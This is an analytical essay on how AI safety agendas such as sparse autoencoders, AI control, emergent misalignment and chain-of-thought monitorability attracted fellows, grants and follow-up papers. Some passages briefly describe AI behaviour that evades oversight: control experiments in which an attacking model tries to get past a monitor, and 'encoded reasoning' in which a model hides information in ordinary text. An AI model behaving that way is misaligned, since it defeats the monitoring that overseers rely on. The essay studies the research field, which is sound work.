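For an agenda to stay staffed, some fellows have to remain in the field. In late 2025 MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its 2026 website lists 75% for alumni from before 2026. The two figures cover different groups, so the lower one isn't evidence of a decline. They also don't show how many alumni stayed with the agenda they had worked on as fellows.

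MATS's more detailed studies are more useful, though their results are less favourable. About five months after the 2024 extension ended, 18 of its 36 fellows answered follow-up questions. Of these, 61% worked on AI safety full-time, another 22% did some safety-related work, and the remaining three people (17%) had no job. Most respondents had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. A third were doing independent research, which many of those considering it had described as unstable.

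About 75% of the extension fellows published something, including blog posts and code. The figure for peer-reviewed papers is less certain. MATS's summary gives 57% as the share of published results that a conference accepted, which would be about 43% of the cohort, but the main text says that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

A larger survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as roughly an upper bound. One column also looks wrong, because it counts all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension as having an outcome at a leading AI company, though that extension had only just begun. This is possibly because some of those fellows had mentors at such companies. The 2024 follow-up had only 18 respondents but is a better guide, because MATS contacted a single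 cohort and reported the people who hadn't found work.

Nanda's record gives a rough idea of how many fellows go on to work on an agenda at the top companies. He had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years, and by August 2025 seven of them were doing interpretability research at such companies. Two more led teams at the AI Security Institute. That is nine out of 50, from one of the most selective streams. Others will have gone to nonprofits, universities or different areas of safety, so the share still doing useful research is higher. But a mentor who opens a stream with four places should probably expect to add at most one long-term specialist to the agenda.

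## Grants and calls for proposals

A fellowship pays for a few months of work. Anyone who wants to stay on an agenda after that needs a salary, which outside universities and the large companies often comes from a grant. Foundations and government bodies award some of their funding through calls for proposals, public notices that list topics, sums and deadlines. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), AI control and emergent misalignment, the first major call to mention the agenda came about a year or more after the founding paper. By then several groups were already publishing on all three. Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitorability is different, because funders were asking for research on models' written reasoning well before the position paper of July 2025.

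### From a topic to a salary

A funder has to notice a topic and write it into a call before paying anyone. Funders rarely publish dates for this stage, though it probably accounts for most of the delay. The later stages have timetables. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* gives one for its 2025 call on technical safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two programmes that year. Its *Grants* page covers the Challenge Fund, and its *How to apply* page covers the Alignment Project.

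| Stage | Open Philanthropy | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 2 weeks | 2–4 weeks | 1 week after the deadline |
| Full application | 6 weeks recommended | about 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Decision | about 2 months | 4 weeks | 3–5 weeks |
| Total up to the decision | about 4 months | 8–10 weeks | 8–10 weeks after the deadline |
| Start | after legal checks | within 2 weeks of signing | within 2 weeks of signing |

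The first plan for the Challenge Fund, set out in UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*, was much slower, with 12 weeks to draw up a shortlist, time for full applications, and another 12 weeks to decide. AISI planned to pay grantees only at the end of the project. It later cut the waiting times and switched to monthly payments in arrears, but grantees still have to cover the first month's salaries themselves, which is easy for a university but may not be possible for someone working alone. AISI says it may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

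If the grant is for a new post, the grantee then has to fill it. The CoT position paper is an example of nearly ideal timing, since it came out about two weeks before the Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025. On the planned timetable, a successful applicant would have heard in November and started between late November and mid-December, about five months after the paper. Hiring someone would have added at least two months if it took as long as it does at Google DeepMind, so the new hire would have started in late January or February 2026 at the earliest.

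Applicants who missed the September deadline had no clear later round to apply to. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI said in February 2026 that the next round would open that summer.

### The calls, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants on 14 December 2023, the same month that Redwood Research published *AI Control*, and set a deadline of 18 February 2024 (Aschenbrenner, 2023). OpenAI raised $10 million for the programme with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university labs, nonprofits and individuals, and a one-year fellowship worth $150,000 to graduate students. OpenAI promised answers within four weeks of the deadline, so applicants should have heard by mid-March, three months after the announcement. Interpretability was one of the programme's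 three main topics, and CoT faithfulness (whether written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer) was on a list of others. *Superalignment Fast Grants* does not give the number of applicants or awards.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on its call for proposals in early 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that the foundation had given only around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The foundation listed 21 research areas, starred eight that it especially wanted to fund, and set a high bar for three others. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, due by 15 April. Open Philanthropy's notice doesn't give the number of applicants or recipients.

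AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, with £5 million in total and up to £200,000 per project. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists the design and evaluation of control protocols as one of four priorities. Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement site, gives a closing date of 1 August.

The Alignment Project, which started with a little over £15 million, has the best-documented results of any of these calls. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI and its partners shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of the applications. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the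 announcement to 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned decision date. The decisions weren't necessarily late, because applicants may have heard before the announcement.

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, another of Schmidt's philanthropies, issued a call for proposals on the science of trustworthy AI. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* gives a deadline of 17 May and offers two sizes of grant, up to $1 million and from $1 million to over $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. Schmidt Sciences also backed the Alignment Project, and a commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* said that at least half of the money for OpenAI's programme came from Schmidt. There were therefore fewer independent funders than calls.

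Other calls in these years mostly funded work on different subjects. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and public services from AI-related risks. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund chose from over 100 proposals, and several of the winners listed in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* were testing biosecurity or cybersecurity risks.

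### When a call first named each agenda

Open Philanthropy's notice has no opening date, so the ranges below run from January 2025 to the April deadline. The upper limit for AI control comes from the Challenge Fund, which named that topic in March.

| Agenda | Start date | First major call to name it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | Open Philanthropy, early 2025 | 15–18 |
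| AI control | December 2023 | Open Philanthropy or the Challenge Fund, early 2025 | 13–15 |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, by May 2026 | 15 or less |
| CoT monitorability | July 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, by May 2026 | 10 or less |

The entry for SAEs is unusual because Open Philanthropy mentioned them while asking for alternatives. It sought new ways of finding the features inside a model, "with a focus on diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders", which it described as the most widely studied approach. It instead starred practical uses of interpretability, noting that interpretability methods had rarely beaten methods that ignore a model's internals. Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view of SAEs in March 2025. OpenAI's broader call for interpretability research, which came two months after Anthropic's paper, was a better fit for researchers seeking funding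 to improve SAEs.

Control did much better, since Open Philanthropy starred control evaluations.

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* cites the founding papers of emergent misalignment, CoT monitorability and control in its list of questions. Schmidt Sciences asks what causes emergent misalignment and what it implies for future systems, much the same question that Betley and colleagues left open in February 2025. The lags for emergent misalignment and CoT monitorability are upper limits, since Schmidt Sciences must have opened its call before the deadline and a smaller funder could have named either topic sooner.

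For CoT monitorability, the ten months are also somewhat artificial. Three to six months before the position paper, Open Philanthropy had starred research on "encoded reasoning", in which a model hides information behind ordinary words. It also wanted models that do little reasoning internally and much more in text. OpenAI had listed CoT faithfulness 19 months before the paper. Neither funder used the word "monitorability", but a researcher could have applied to either with a project that would now count as part of the agenda.

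### Why funders choose topics in advance

From a list of topics, applicants can learn what a funder will pay for, and people outside the field can learn what the problems are. OpenAI was looking for researchers who had never worked on alignment. AISI organised its topics by academic discipline so that an economist or a mathematician could go straight to the relevant questions. This seems to have worked, since the Alignment Project's winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford team working on more predictable training methods. Neither project looks like a follow-up to any of the four founding papers, although the economists mention control.

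Funders don't claim that their lists of research topics are ranked by importance. Open Philanthropy drew up its list with technical advisors and said the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew. It had two scenarios in mind: AI agents of roughly human ability that develop aims their makers didn't intend, and later systems so capable that today's safety methods stop working. UK AISI warns in *Our priority research areas* that it describes some topics in more detail than others mostly because its staff and collaborators have worked on them.

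A topic is more likely to get onto a funder's list if people close to the funder already work on it. Control is an example. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) came out the week the Alignment Project opened and set out the kinds of control research the project might fund. One co-author was Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, where the agenda began. He knows the open problems as well as anyone, but a newer agenda has no one comparable to write its part of the call.

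Most funders leave some room for ideas that aren't listed. Schmidt Sciences and AISI invited proposals on other questions that served the same aims. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside its 21 areas but gave priority to work within them. It also set a high bar for proposals on three topics, including entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. The high bar is a reasonable way to avoid weak proposals, but it makes such a call a poor source of money for a new idea in that area.

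### Faster money

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, lists several quicker routes, though its figures are often best guesses. Manifund, an open online platform, can turn a grant around in days because it gives budgets to "regrantors", individuals who each decide alone what to support. It made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, averaging around $26,000. The Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but it is in a transition that may delay payments. Other routes include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which specialises in urgent gaps, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which started making small, fast grants in 2026.

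Some funders fall in between. Lightcone Commons, also new in 2026, plans four rounds a year, with two months between the first deadline and its recommendations. If the deadlines are evenly spaced, the average wait for the next one is 1.5 months, so the total wait for recommendations is about three and a half months.

An average Manifund grant might cover a few months of one person's time and some computing. That could be enough for an experiment on emergent misalignment with a small open model, but it wouldn't pay a senior member of a control team for a year. Fast funding routes therefore suit the agendas that need the least money.

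General support lets groups move faster still. Open Philanthropy's call included grants to existing nonprofits for their work as a whole, which let them decide what to study. A group with this kind of grant can change topic immediately, whereas one with a project grant, typically lasting six months to two years, may have to finish the project or ask permission to stop. But no public record shows when groups with general support change topic, so a history based on calls will understate its effect.

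The lags in the table measure only calls for proposals, so they also leave out grants that a funder arranges privately. According to the *Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its own grantees instead of waiting for applications. Its first grant for an agenda could easily come before its first call on the subject.

### Do grants lead or follow?

The evidence is clearest for emergent misalignment. On Open Philanthropy's published timetable, someone who applied a week after the preprint and needed only two weeks to write the full proposal would have heard back in early June. Six follow-ups appeared that month, so a standard grant from the call can't have paid for much of the work behind them. An applicant who waited until the April deadline and took six weeks to write the proposal would have heard in August, when the founding team's list already had 15 items. Open Philanthropy said it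 could speed up some grants for research expenses such as access to commercial models, and those might have arrived in time.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by June 2024, and none of them needed a grant. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals came at least seven months later. By then, Open Philanthropy could add people to interpretability as a whole, but it had little reason to add them to SAE research.

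For control, funding and hiring happened together. The Challenge Fund opened three weeks before the first control conference, around the time AISI was hiring its own control team. This suggests that one decision to take control seriously led to both the jobs and the grants. The call may well have helped the agenda spread from Redwood and a few large institutions to universities, but it can't have started the agenda.

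Grants probably had little to do with the position paper on CoT monitorability, although this agenda is the best case for grants leading research. Two funders had asked for related research before the paper came out, and Open Philanthropy had made it one of its favourite topics. But more than half of the paper's authors worked at three large companies, and OpenAI had published its own study in March 2025, about when Open Philanthropy's call was open. Grants from that call would have started to produce papers in the autumn at the earliest. Open Philanthropy seems to have noticed the same problem as the researchers at about the same time, which isn't surprising, since it relies on technical advisors from the field.

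Funders can lead when they choose a subject themselves and commit enough money to it. In 2024, ARIA, a British government agency for speculative research, announced £59 million for a project called Safeguarded AI, almost four times what the Alignment Project had at its launch. None of the four agendas began this way. For three of them, the first dedicated calls could sustain and broaden work that was already under way. Earlier donations still mattered because they paid for researchers at nonprofits like Redwood who were free to pursue an idea before anyone had named it.

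### What the public figures leave out

Arb Research's 2025 review puts funding for emergent misalignment at over $1 million. This figure is hard to match to grant records because Open Philanthropy's notice lists no recipients, and the Alignment Project's awards and the Schmidt call both came after the period the review covers. The money could have come from grants under Open Philanthropy's call or from general support. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the group doesn't collate public funding figures, so the number is better treated as a rough note on one agenda than as a total.

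The $1 million figure is probably less than the work cost. Arb Research estimates the staff at 10 to 50 people. Divided among ten people, $1 million is $100,000 each, which is a plausible salary, but divided among 50 it is only $20,000. Companies, universities and fellowship programmes must have paid for many of the people it did not cover, and public lists rarely include their spending on a single topic.

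AISI has published the full list of its 60 grantees, so somebody could sort the projects by agenda and add up the money, but nobody can do that for the companies. Arb Research puts Google DeepMind's declared spending for 2024 at £1.3 billion, excluding most of the cost of training and running Gemini, and gives no separate figure for safety. If just 2% of that went to safety work, it would be £26 million, about as much as the whole Alignment Project.

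## Why some agendas filled quickly and others stayed small

The four agendas differed much more in how soon papers appeared than in how soon funders named them. The table shows months from each agenda's default start date. An asterisk marks an entry that would change substantially with another reasonable start date, and "unknown" means no public record gives a date for the step.

| Step | Sparse autoencoders (October 2023) | AI control (December 2023) | Emergent misalignment (February 2025) | CoT monitorability (July 2025) |
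|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outside follow-up | 6 or less* | 13 or less | 2–4 | 3* |
| First paper from a large company | 6* | 13 or less | 4 | not applicable |
| Tenth follow-up | 14 or less* | 23 or less | 5–6 | unknown |
| First fellowship stream | before the start date* | 13, possibly 6 | no stream of that name | 11, earlier under other names* |
| First dedicated team | unknown | 14 or less | unknown | unknown |
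| First grant call | 15–18* | 13–15 | 15 or less | 10 or less* |
| First conference | unknown | 15 | unknown | unknown |

Emergent misalignment had ten follow-ups within about six months. Control had only five listed outputs in 2024, so its tenth probably took more than a year. All four agendas got a grant call within 18 months, regardless of how quickly follow-up papers appeared. Counting SAEs from Conjecture's interim report of December 2022 would add ten months to most of the figures in their column and make them the slowest of the four to get a grant call.

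An explanation of fast uptake therefore has to account for the papers first. Teams and conferences need a separate explanation, because control was slow to produce papers but is the only one of the four agendas with clear dates for both teams and conferences.

### What a first result costs

Emergent misalignment took very little compute to study. Running a language model with N parameters takes roughly 2N arithmetic operations per token, and training it takes roughly 6N. If each of the 6,000 examples in the insecure-code data is 300 tokens long, the data has 1.8 million tokens, and one pass of fine-tuning takes about 1.1 × 10⁷ × N operations. Recording 8 billion activations, the number Bricken and colleagues used to train their sparse autoencoder (SAE), takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ × N operations on a model of the same size. That is about 1,500 times as much, not counting the compute needed to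 train the SAE itself.

On one chip running 10¹⁴ operations a second, fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model takes under four minutes, and the recording takes almost four days. A doctoral student can afford four days on one chip, so computing costs can't have kept many people out of SAE research. But the difference matters to someone who wants to try 20 variations of an experiment in a week. Arb Research lists follow-ups including *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, by Valerio Pepe and Armaan Tipirneni, and, under activation engineering, Jacob Dunefsky's *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*.

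In 2024, three public tools removed much of the remaining barrier to SAE research. SAELens is a software library for training and analysing SAEs, and Neuronpedia is a website that shows which passages activate a given feature. Researchers were using both by the spring. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 trained SAEs. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Anyone who downloaded it could study features without training an SAE.

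These tools can't explain why the companies joined, because DeepMind and OpenAI had both published on SAEs before Gemma Scope came out, but they may explain some of the later growth. In the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, studies of SAE design rose from 5 in 2024 to 12 in 2025 (a factor of 2.4), while all other SAE studies rose from 13 to 41 (a factor of 3.2). Faster growth in the second group is what we would expect if ready-made SAEs mainly help people who want to use the method, but the numbers are small and the survey dates many papers late.

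It is also hard to tell whether the available tools caused an agenda to grow or were built because it was already popular. *Innovation adoption* (2021), a study of how algorithms spread through citations, notes that popular algorithms usually have tools on the code-sharing site GitHub that newcomers can adopt quickly. But programmers write tools for algorithms that are already popular. Google DeepMind, for example, would hardly have paid to train the hundreds of SAEs in Gemma Scope if nobody had wanted them.

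Research on CoT monitorability depended more on access to models' reasoning text than on computing power. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, while DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights and visible reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a broad study of R1's reasoning, lists the lack of access to o1's reasoning as a limitation because the researchers couldn't tell how far their findings applied to other models. They also cite the cost of querying R1 on full datasets as one reason their experiments were only initial investigations.

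An explanation based on access fits the dates fairly well, since papers on the subject picked up in the first half of 2025, before the position paper. However, OpenAI's March study relied on reasoning that outsiders couldn't see. R1 let more people work on the subject, but employees of the large companies didn't need it to do so.

A first experiment in control takes more work. A researcher needs a realistic task, a model that attacks, a monitor, and a rule for what happens when the monitor flags something, and then has to let the attacking model try to defeat the setup. Two shared test settings, ControlArena and SHADE-Arena, appear on the 2025 list. Before they existed, each group had to build more of the setup itself, which probably explains some of the slow start.

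### A surprising result and a number to improve

Emergent misalignment also had a result that people wanted explained, and a misalignment rate that anyone could remeasure under different conditions. It is usually hard to judge afterwards whether a result was surprising, because a paper with 15 follow-ups looks important in hindsight. Here the evidence is better than usual, because the founding team surveyed experts before publication.

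SAE researchers could also measure their progress by reconstruction quality for a given number of active features, and they competed on this measure with new designs in 2024. It turned out to be a poor guide to whether SAEs were useful, so a clear measure can evidently attract researchers even if it measures the wrong thing.

This explanation fits the other two agendas less well. Control experiments produce a clear number, the share of attacks that get past a safeguard, but the founding paper contained no comparable surprise. The position paper on CoT monitorability had neither a surprise nor a number, and OpenAI's test suite followed only in December 2025, when a good deal of work was already public.

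The shallow reviews are a problematic test of this because, according to Arb Research, they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. An agenda whose members spend two years working out what to measure will look small in them even if it has plenty of staff.

### Endorsement and money

SAEs are the best evidence that a large company's backing matters. Conjecture's report attracted only a few replications, whereas two other large companies followed Anthropic's paper within eight months. But Anthropic's paper also reported much better results on a real language model, as had a paper by Cunningham and colleagues a few weeks earlier. Some newcomers would have been drawn by the results no matter who published them.

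Emergent misalignment shows that an agenda can attract researchers without a famous sponsor. Its founding paper came from a small nonprofit and its collaborators. OpenAI's study appeared in June 2025, the same month as five other follow-ups, so work on those five must have started before OpenAI's endorsement was public.

Money explains the number of papers even less well. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists $6,398,000 in publicly announced funding for control in 2023 and 2024, with nine FTEs and five outputs. For Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops in a model during training, it lists $700,050, "10+?" FTEs and four outputs. Control had about nine times as much money for a similar number of people and papers. Part of the difference may be accounting, because a grant to Redwood as a whole could also pay for work other than control.

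Sponsorship explains the later steps in AI control research, which needed institutions such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It also explains why industry norms on chain-of-thought monitoring spread quickly.

Ideas can also spread when people change jobs. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) tests whether faculty hiring brought five research topics to computer science departments more often than would be expected by chance. It did for four of them, including quantum computing and mechanism design. The difference wasn't significant for deep learning, possibly because the topic was so popular that most departments took it up without hiring anyone. Emergent misalignment resembles deep learning in this respect. Control and CoT monitoring look more like the other four topics, since institutions hired for control and people such as Tomek Korbak took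 their CoT work to new employers.

### Five agendas that stayed smaller

The four agendas discussed so far are all successes. On Arb Research's 2025 list, the first 44 entries after the companies have a median of eight or nine outputs. These four have 44, 22, 17 and 17, which puts them all in the top seven. Whatever they have in common could be just as common among agendas that failed to grow, so the explanations need testing on some that grew less.

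| Agenda | Start date | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental interpretability | July 2023 | 4 outputs, "10+?" FTEs | 14 outputs, 10–50 FTEs |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | December 2023 | 5 outputs, 10–50 FTEs | 4 outputs, 2–20 FTEs |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | May 2024 | 3 outputs, 10–50 FTEs | 5 outputs, 10–100 FTEs |
| Gradient routing | October 2024 | no separate estimate | 4 outputs within another entry |
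| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | not yet proposed | 4 outputs, no FTE estimate |

Weak-to-strong generalisation fits the explanations above least well. OpenAI's Superalignment team proposed it in the same month that Redwood proposed control. Researchers study whether a weak supervisor, such as a person overseeing a much smarter AI, can get good work out of a stronger model. They train a small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and fine-tune a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They then compare this larger model with one trained on correct labels.

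Let w be the small model's score, s the score of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and c the score of the large model trained on correct labels. Weak supervision recovers a share (s − w)/(c − w) of the gap between w and c. If w = 60, s = 70 and c = 80, it recovers half.

This agenda had a large sponsor, a simple measure and an experiment that outsiders could repeat with small open models. It also had dedicated money as one of the topics of OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. Yet its FTE estimate fell between the 2024 and 2025 reviews, and only two of its four outputs in 2025 have its name in their titles.

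The most plausible reason is that its founders and sponsor moved on. The 2024 entry lists eight people, including Jan Leike, who had led the work at OpenAI. The 2025 entry lists three, and only Nora Belrose is in both. By then Leike was running a team at Anthropic, and Superalignment had no named successor. But the founders of emergent misalignment wrote or co-wrote several of the follow-ups to their own paper, and Redwood kept working on control through its slow first year.

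The decline may also be smaller than it looks. Arb Research lists another weak-to-strong paper under a neighbouring heading, and academics who study how models learn from noisy labels could easily continue this work without connecting it to AI safety. Searching machine learning conference papers would test this better than relying on a list of safety agendas.

Guaranteed-safe AI had prominent supporters, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and more than $10 million in announced funding by the end of 2024. It aims to build an AI system whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. This takes a detailed model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a way to prove that a proposed action complies. A student can't produce a convincing version of that in a month. The difficulty of getting started explains the small number of papers well, and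 funding and prominent support evidently weren't enough to overcome it. Two of the five outputs on the 2025 list are benchmarks, which may make smaller projects possible. Papers are also a poor measure of this agenda, since some of the funding goes into building software.

Newcomers to developmental interpretability need specialist knowledge more than computing power. The agenda draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about how the geometry of a learning problem affects what a model learns, which few safety researchers know. Its outputs rose from four to 14, or from 1.3% to 1.8% of the reviews' links, though the 2025 entry covers learning dynamics in general and not just Timaeus. It never had a rush like the one into emergent misalignment in June 2025, but its 14 outputs are close to that agenda's 17.

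Gradient routing trains a network so that chosen data changes only a chosen part of it. A developer could confine dangerous knowledge to one region and then delete that region. The Arb Research list puts the founding paper under unlearning, alongside a research agenda and two other papers on pre-training methods. That is at most three follow-ups in 13 months, which is very few for an idea that is easy to explain. The likely obstacle is that the method has to operate while the model is learning the material, so a persuasive test requires training a model, often from scratch. Researchers working on emergent misalignment could start from an already trained model. Gradient routing also competes with leaving the dangerous text out of the training data, which developers already know how to do.

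Inoculation prompting is too recent to count as a slow agenda. When training data contains bad behaviour, the developer adds an instruction asking for it, so the model learns to behave badly on request and should do so less when the instruction is absent. Results from the "educational" comparison models in the founding paper on emergent misalignment had already suggested this effect.

Inoculation prompting had little time to grow before the 2025 review's coverage ended, less than two months after the founding papers came out. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) lists three papers. Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz co-wrote two of them, and the third, led by Daniel Tan, shares no authors with those two, so at least two groups reached the idea at about the same time. The agenda may also never need many people, because a company can adopt the method by editing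 its training prompts.

Ease of entry fits these cases best. Agendas with quick, cheap experiments got papers sooner, with weak-to-strong generalisation as the main exception. Differences in whether founders stayed with the subject would explain that exception. But there are only nine agendas and at least four explanations, all proposed after the outcomes were known. Someone could make a stronger case by scoring new proposals on ease of entry, clarity and sponsorship in the month they appear, then checking the scores against outcomes two years later.

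### How fast topics spread in machine learning

Few new topics in machine learning grow quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted 80,814 papers from five leading conferences by topic. Of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, only 30 (13.5%) reached three times their 2022 count in any of the next three years. The conferences' total output grew 2.3-fold over the same period, so a topic that had tripled by 2025 had increased its share of all papers by only about a third.

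Early growth is a poor guide to how large a topic will become. Khanbayov and Kurban identified 71 topics that, in 2022, were recent and still of moderate size, had appeared at three or more of the five conferences, and had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the previous two years. Of these, 19 went on to triple. The other 52 included federated learning, which peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count, and contrastive learning, which peaked at 2.1 times. An agenda with many papers in its first year could therefore easily level off in its third.

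For topics that take off, the reported delay between first appearing at scale and surging across conferences is one to three years, and about two on average. That average comes from just five cases, including transformers and diffusion models. All five were successes, so the average has the same selection problem as the four safety agendas.

Mechanistic interpretability, which belongs largely to AI safety and includes work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), grew from 13 papers in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, or from about 0.1% to 0.5% of all accepted papers. It surged about two years after reaching a noticeable size, which is almost exactly average for the topics studied.

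The comparison that makes emergent misalignment look much faster isn't quite fair, because a preprint can appear months before the conference version, and a dozen follow-ups are far fewer than a surge across several conferences. A better comparison is with DeepSeek-R1, another result that outsiders could build on at once. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the attempts to reproduce R1 in about the first three months after its release. DeepSeek had published the model but not its training data, so other groups made their own. The survey's table lists eight such projects, with between 817 and 1.4 million training examples, though one wasn't mainly an attempt to reproduce R1. Three months after its founding paper, emergent misalignment had one follow-up on the founding team's list.

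R1 had huge publicity and obvious commercial value, so it should have attracted people faster. But the response to it shows that a few months is ordinary in machine learning when the result is striking and the first experiment needs few resources. The pace had been rising for years. In about 300,000 preprints from 15 scientific fields, Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found that the average age of the works cited in AI papers fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They attribute this to new knowledge arriving at ever shorter intervals. *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (2020) reports that new methods were also reaching new datasets faster, and Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, found faster diffusion in all five subfields they compared.

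AI safety therefore seems to have moved about as fast as the rest of machine learning. Work on emergent misalignment grew quickly by most standards, but more slowly in its first three months than work on R1, and interpretability took about the usual time. The institutional steps that control needed took over a year, but none of these studies measures how long other machine learning topics wait for a dedicated team or a government grant.

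## What fast follow-up does to the value of being early

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered whether people worried about threats to humanity's survival should start work at once or wait. He called the main reason for waiting "nearsightedness". People see distant problems poorly, so someone who starts decades ahead may pick the wrong risk or approach, or do something mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

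He thought other kinds of work gained from an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if someone corrects it soon. He guessed that an hour of early movement building could bring in enough people to produce a hundred hours of later labour. He thought early research could help too, but mainly where it has these effects, for example by giving a subject academic credibility or giving newcomers something to gather around.

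A founding paper can do the same on a smaller scale. Betley and colleagues' paper gave other researchers a question about emergent misalignment and an experiment they could repeat, and much of its value comes from the work that followed.

Ord's discount for nearsightedness has probably shrunk since then. He was looking 25 to 35 years ahead, because the median expert in a survey he cited gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah expected safety to depend on control measures in the near future, so anyone who chooses to work on control now can see the problem much more clearly. But the worry that somebody else would have done the work anyway hasn't shrunk, and it grows as the field follows up faster.

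### Finding an idea and joining early

A researcher can be early by finding an idea or by joining an agenda before most others do. The early-mover premium is the extra value of working before others arrive. A simple model with illustrative numbers gives very different premiums for these two ways of being early.

Suppose a team publishes a finding T months earlier than anyone else would have, and F FTEs follow it up. Once those FTEs would have started anyway, the agenda is F × T/12 person-years of work ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If T is 6 and F is 30, the gain is 15 person-years. Thirty is the middle of the range the 2025 shallow review gives for emergent misalignment, but the six months is a guess.

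Those 30 people would otherwise have done other work. Let a be the value of a person-year of that work, relative to a person-year on the agenda. The net gain is then (F × T/12)(1 − a), or 7.5 person-years if the other work was half as valuable.

Two people who join three months before the crowd add 2 × 3/12 = 0.5 person-years, or 0.25 after the same discount. If the crowd had arrived 18 months after them instead, they would have added 3 person-years before the discount. Fast follow-up therefore removes most of the extra value of joining early.

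Fast follow-up has a less obvious effect on the premium for finding the idea, because the lag doesn't appear in the formula. If someone finds the idea six months sooner, other researchers also take it up six months sooner, whether the lag is three months or 18. Faster follow-up therefore raises the premium only if it changes something else.

A deadline is one such case. Suppose the work stops being useful 21 months after the finding, because companies have built the systems it was meant for by then. With a lag of three months, the crowd gets 18 months of useful work. It would have had 12 if the finding had come six months later, so the gain from being early is still 15 person-years. With a lag of 18 months, the crowd gets three months instead of none, and the gain falls to 7.5 person-years. Speed also helps if it makes the crowd bigger, which might happen where people can change topic without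 changing jobs.

### When the premium on finding an idea disappears

| Case | Months sooner (T) | FTEs who follow (F) | Value of their other work (a) | Net gain in person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other work worth nothing | 6 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Other work half as valuable | 6 | 30 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Other work nearly as valuable | 6 | 30 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Someone else was a month behind | 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
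| Hardly anyone follows | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The new idea is a weak lead | 6 | 30 | 1.2 | −3 |

The case where someone else was a month behind is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues and Anthropic's team published on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) within about a month of each other, and at least two groups came up with inoculation prompting at about the same time. A large T is more plausible for emergent misalignment, since the team found it by accident and the experts it surveyed were surprised. But developers fine-tune models all the time, and nobody knows how long the next person would have taken to notice it.

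Most attempts to find a new agenda also don't attract many other researchers. Someone who joins an existing agenda early adds one person-year of work for each person-year spent. If an attempt to find a new one takes a person-year and succeeds with probability p, it adds 15p person-years on average, so more than one attempt in 15 has to succeed for searching to add more than joining. If the other work is half as valuable, the threshold doubles to two in 15. Failed attempts rarely leave a public record, so there is no good estimate of p.

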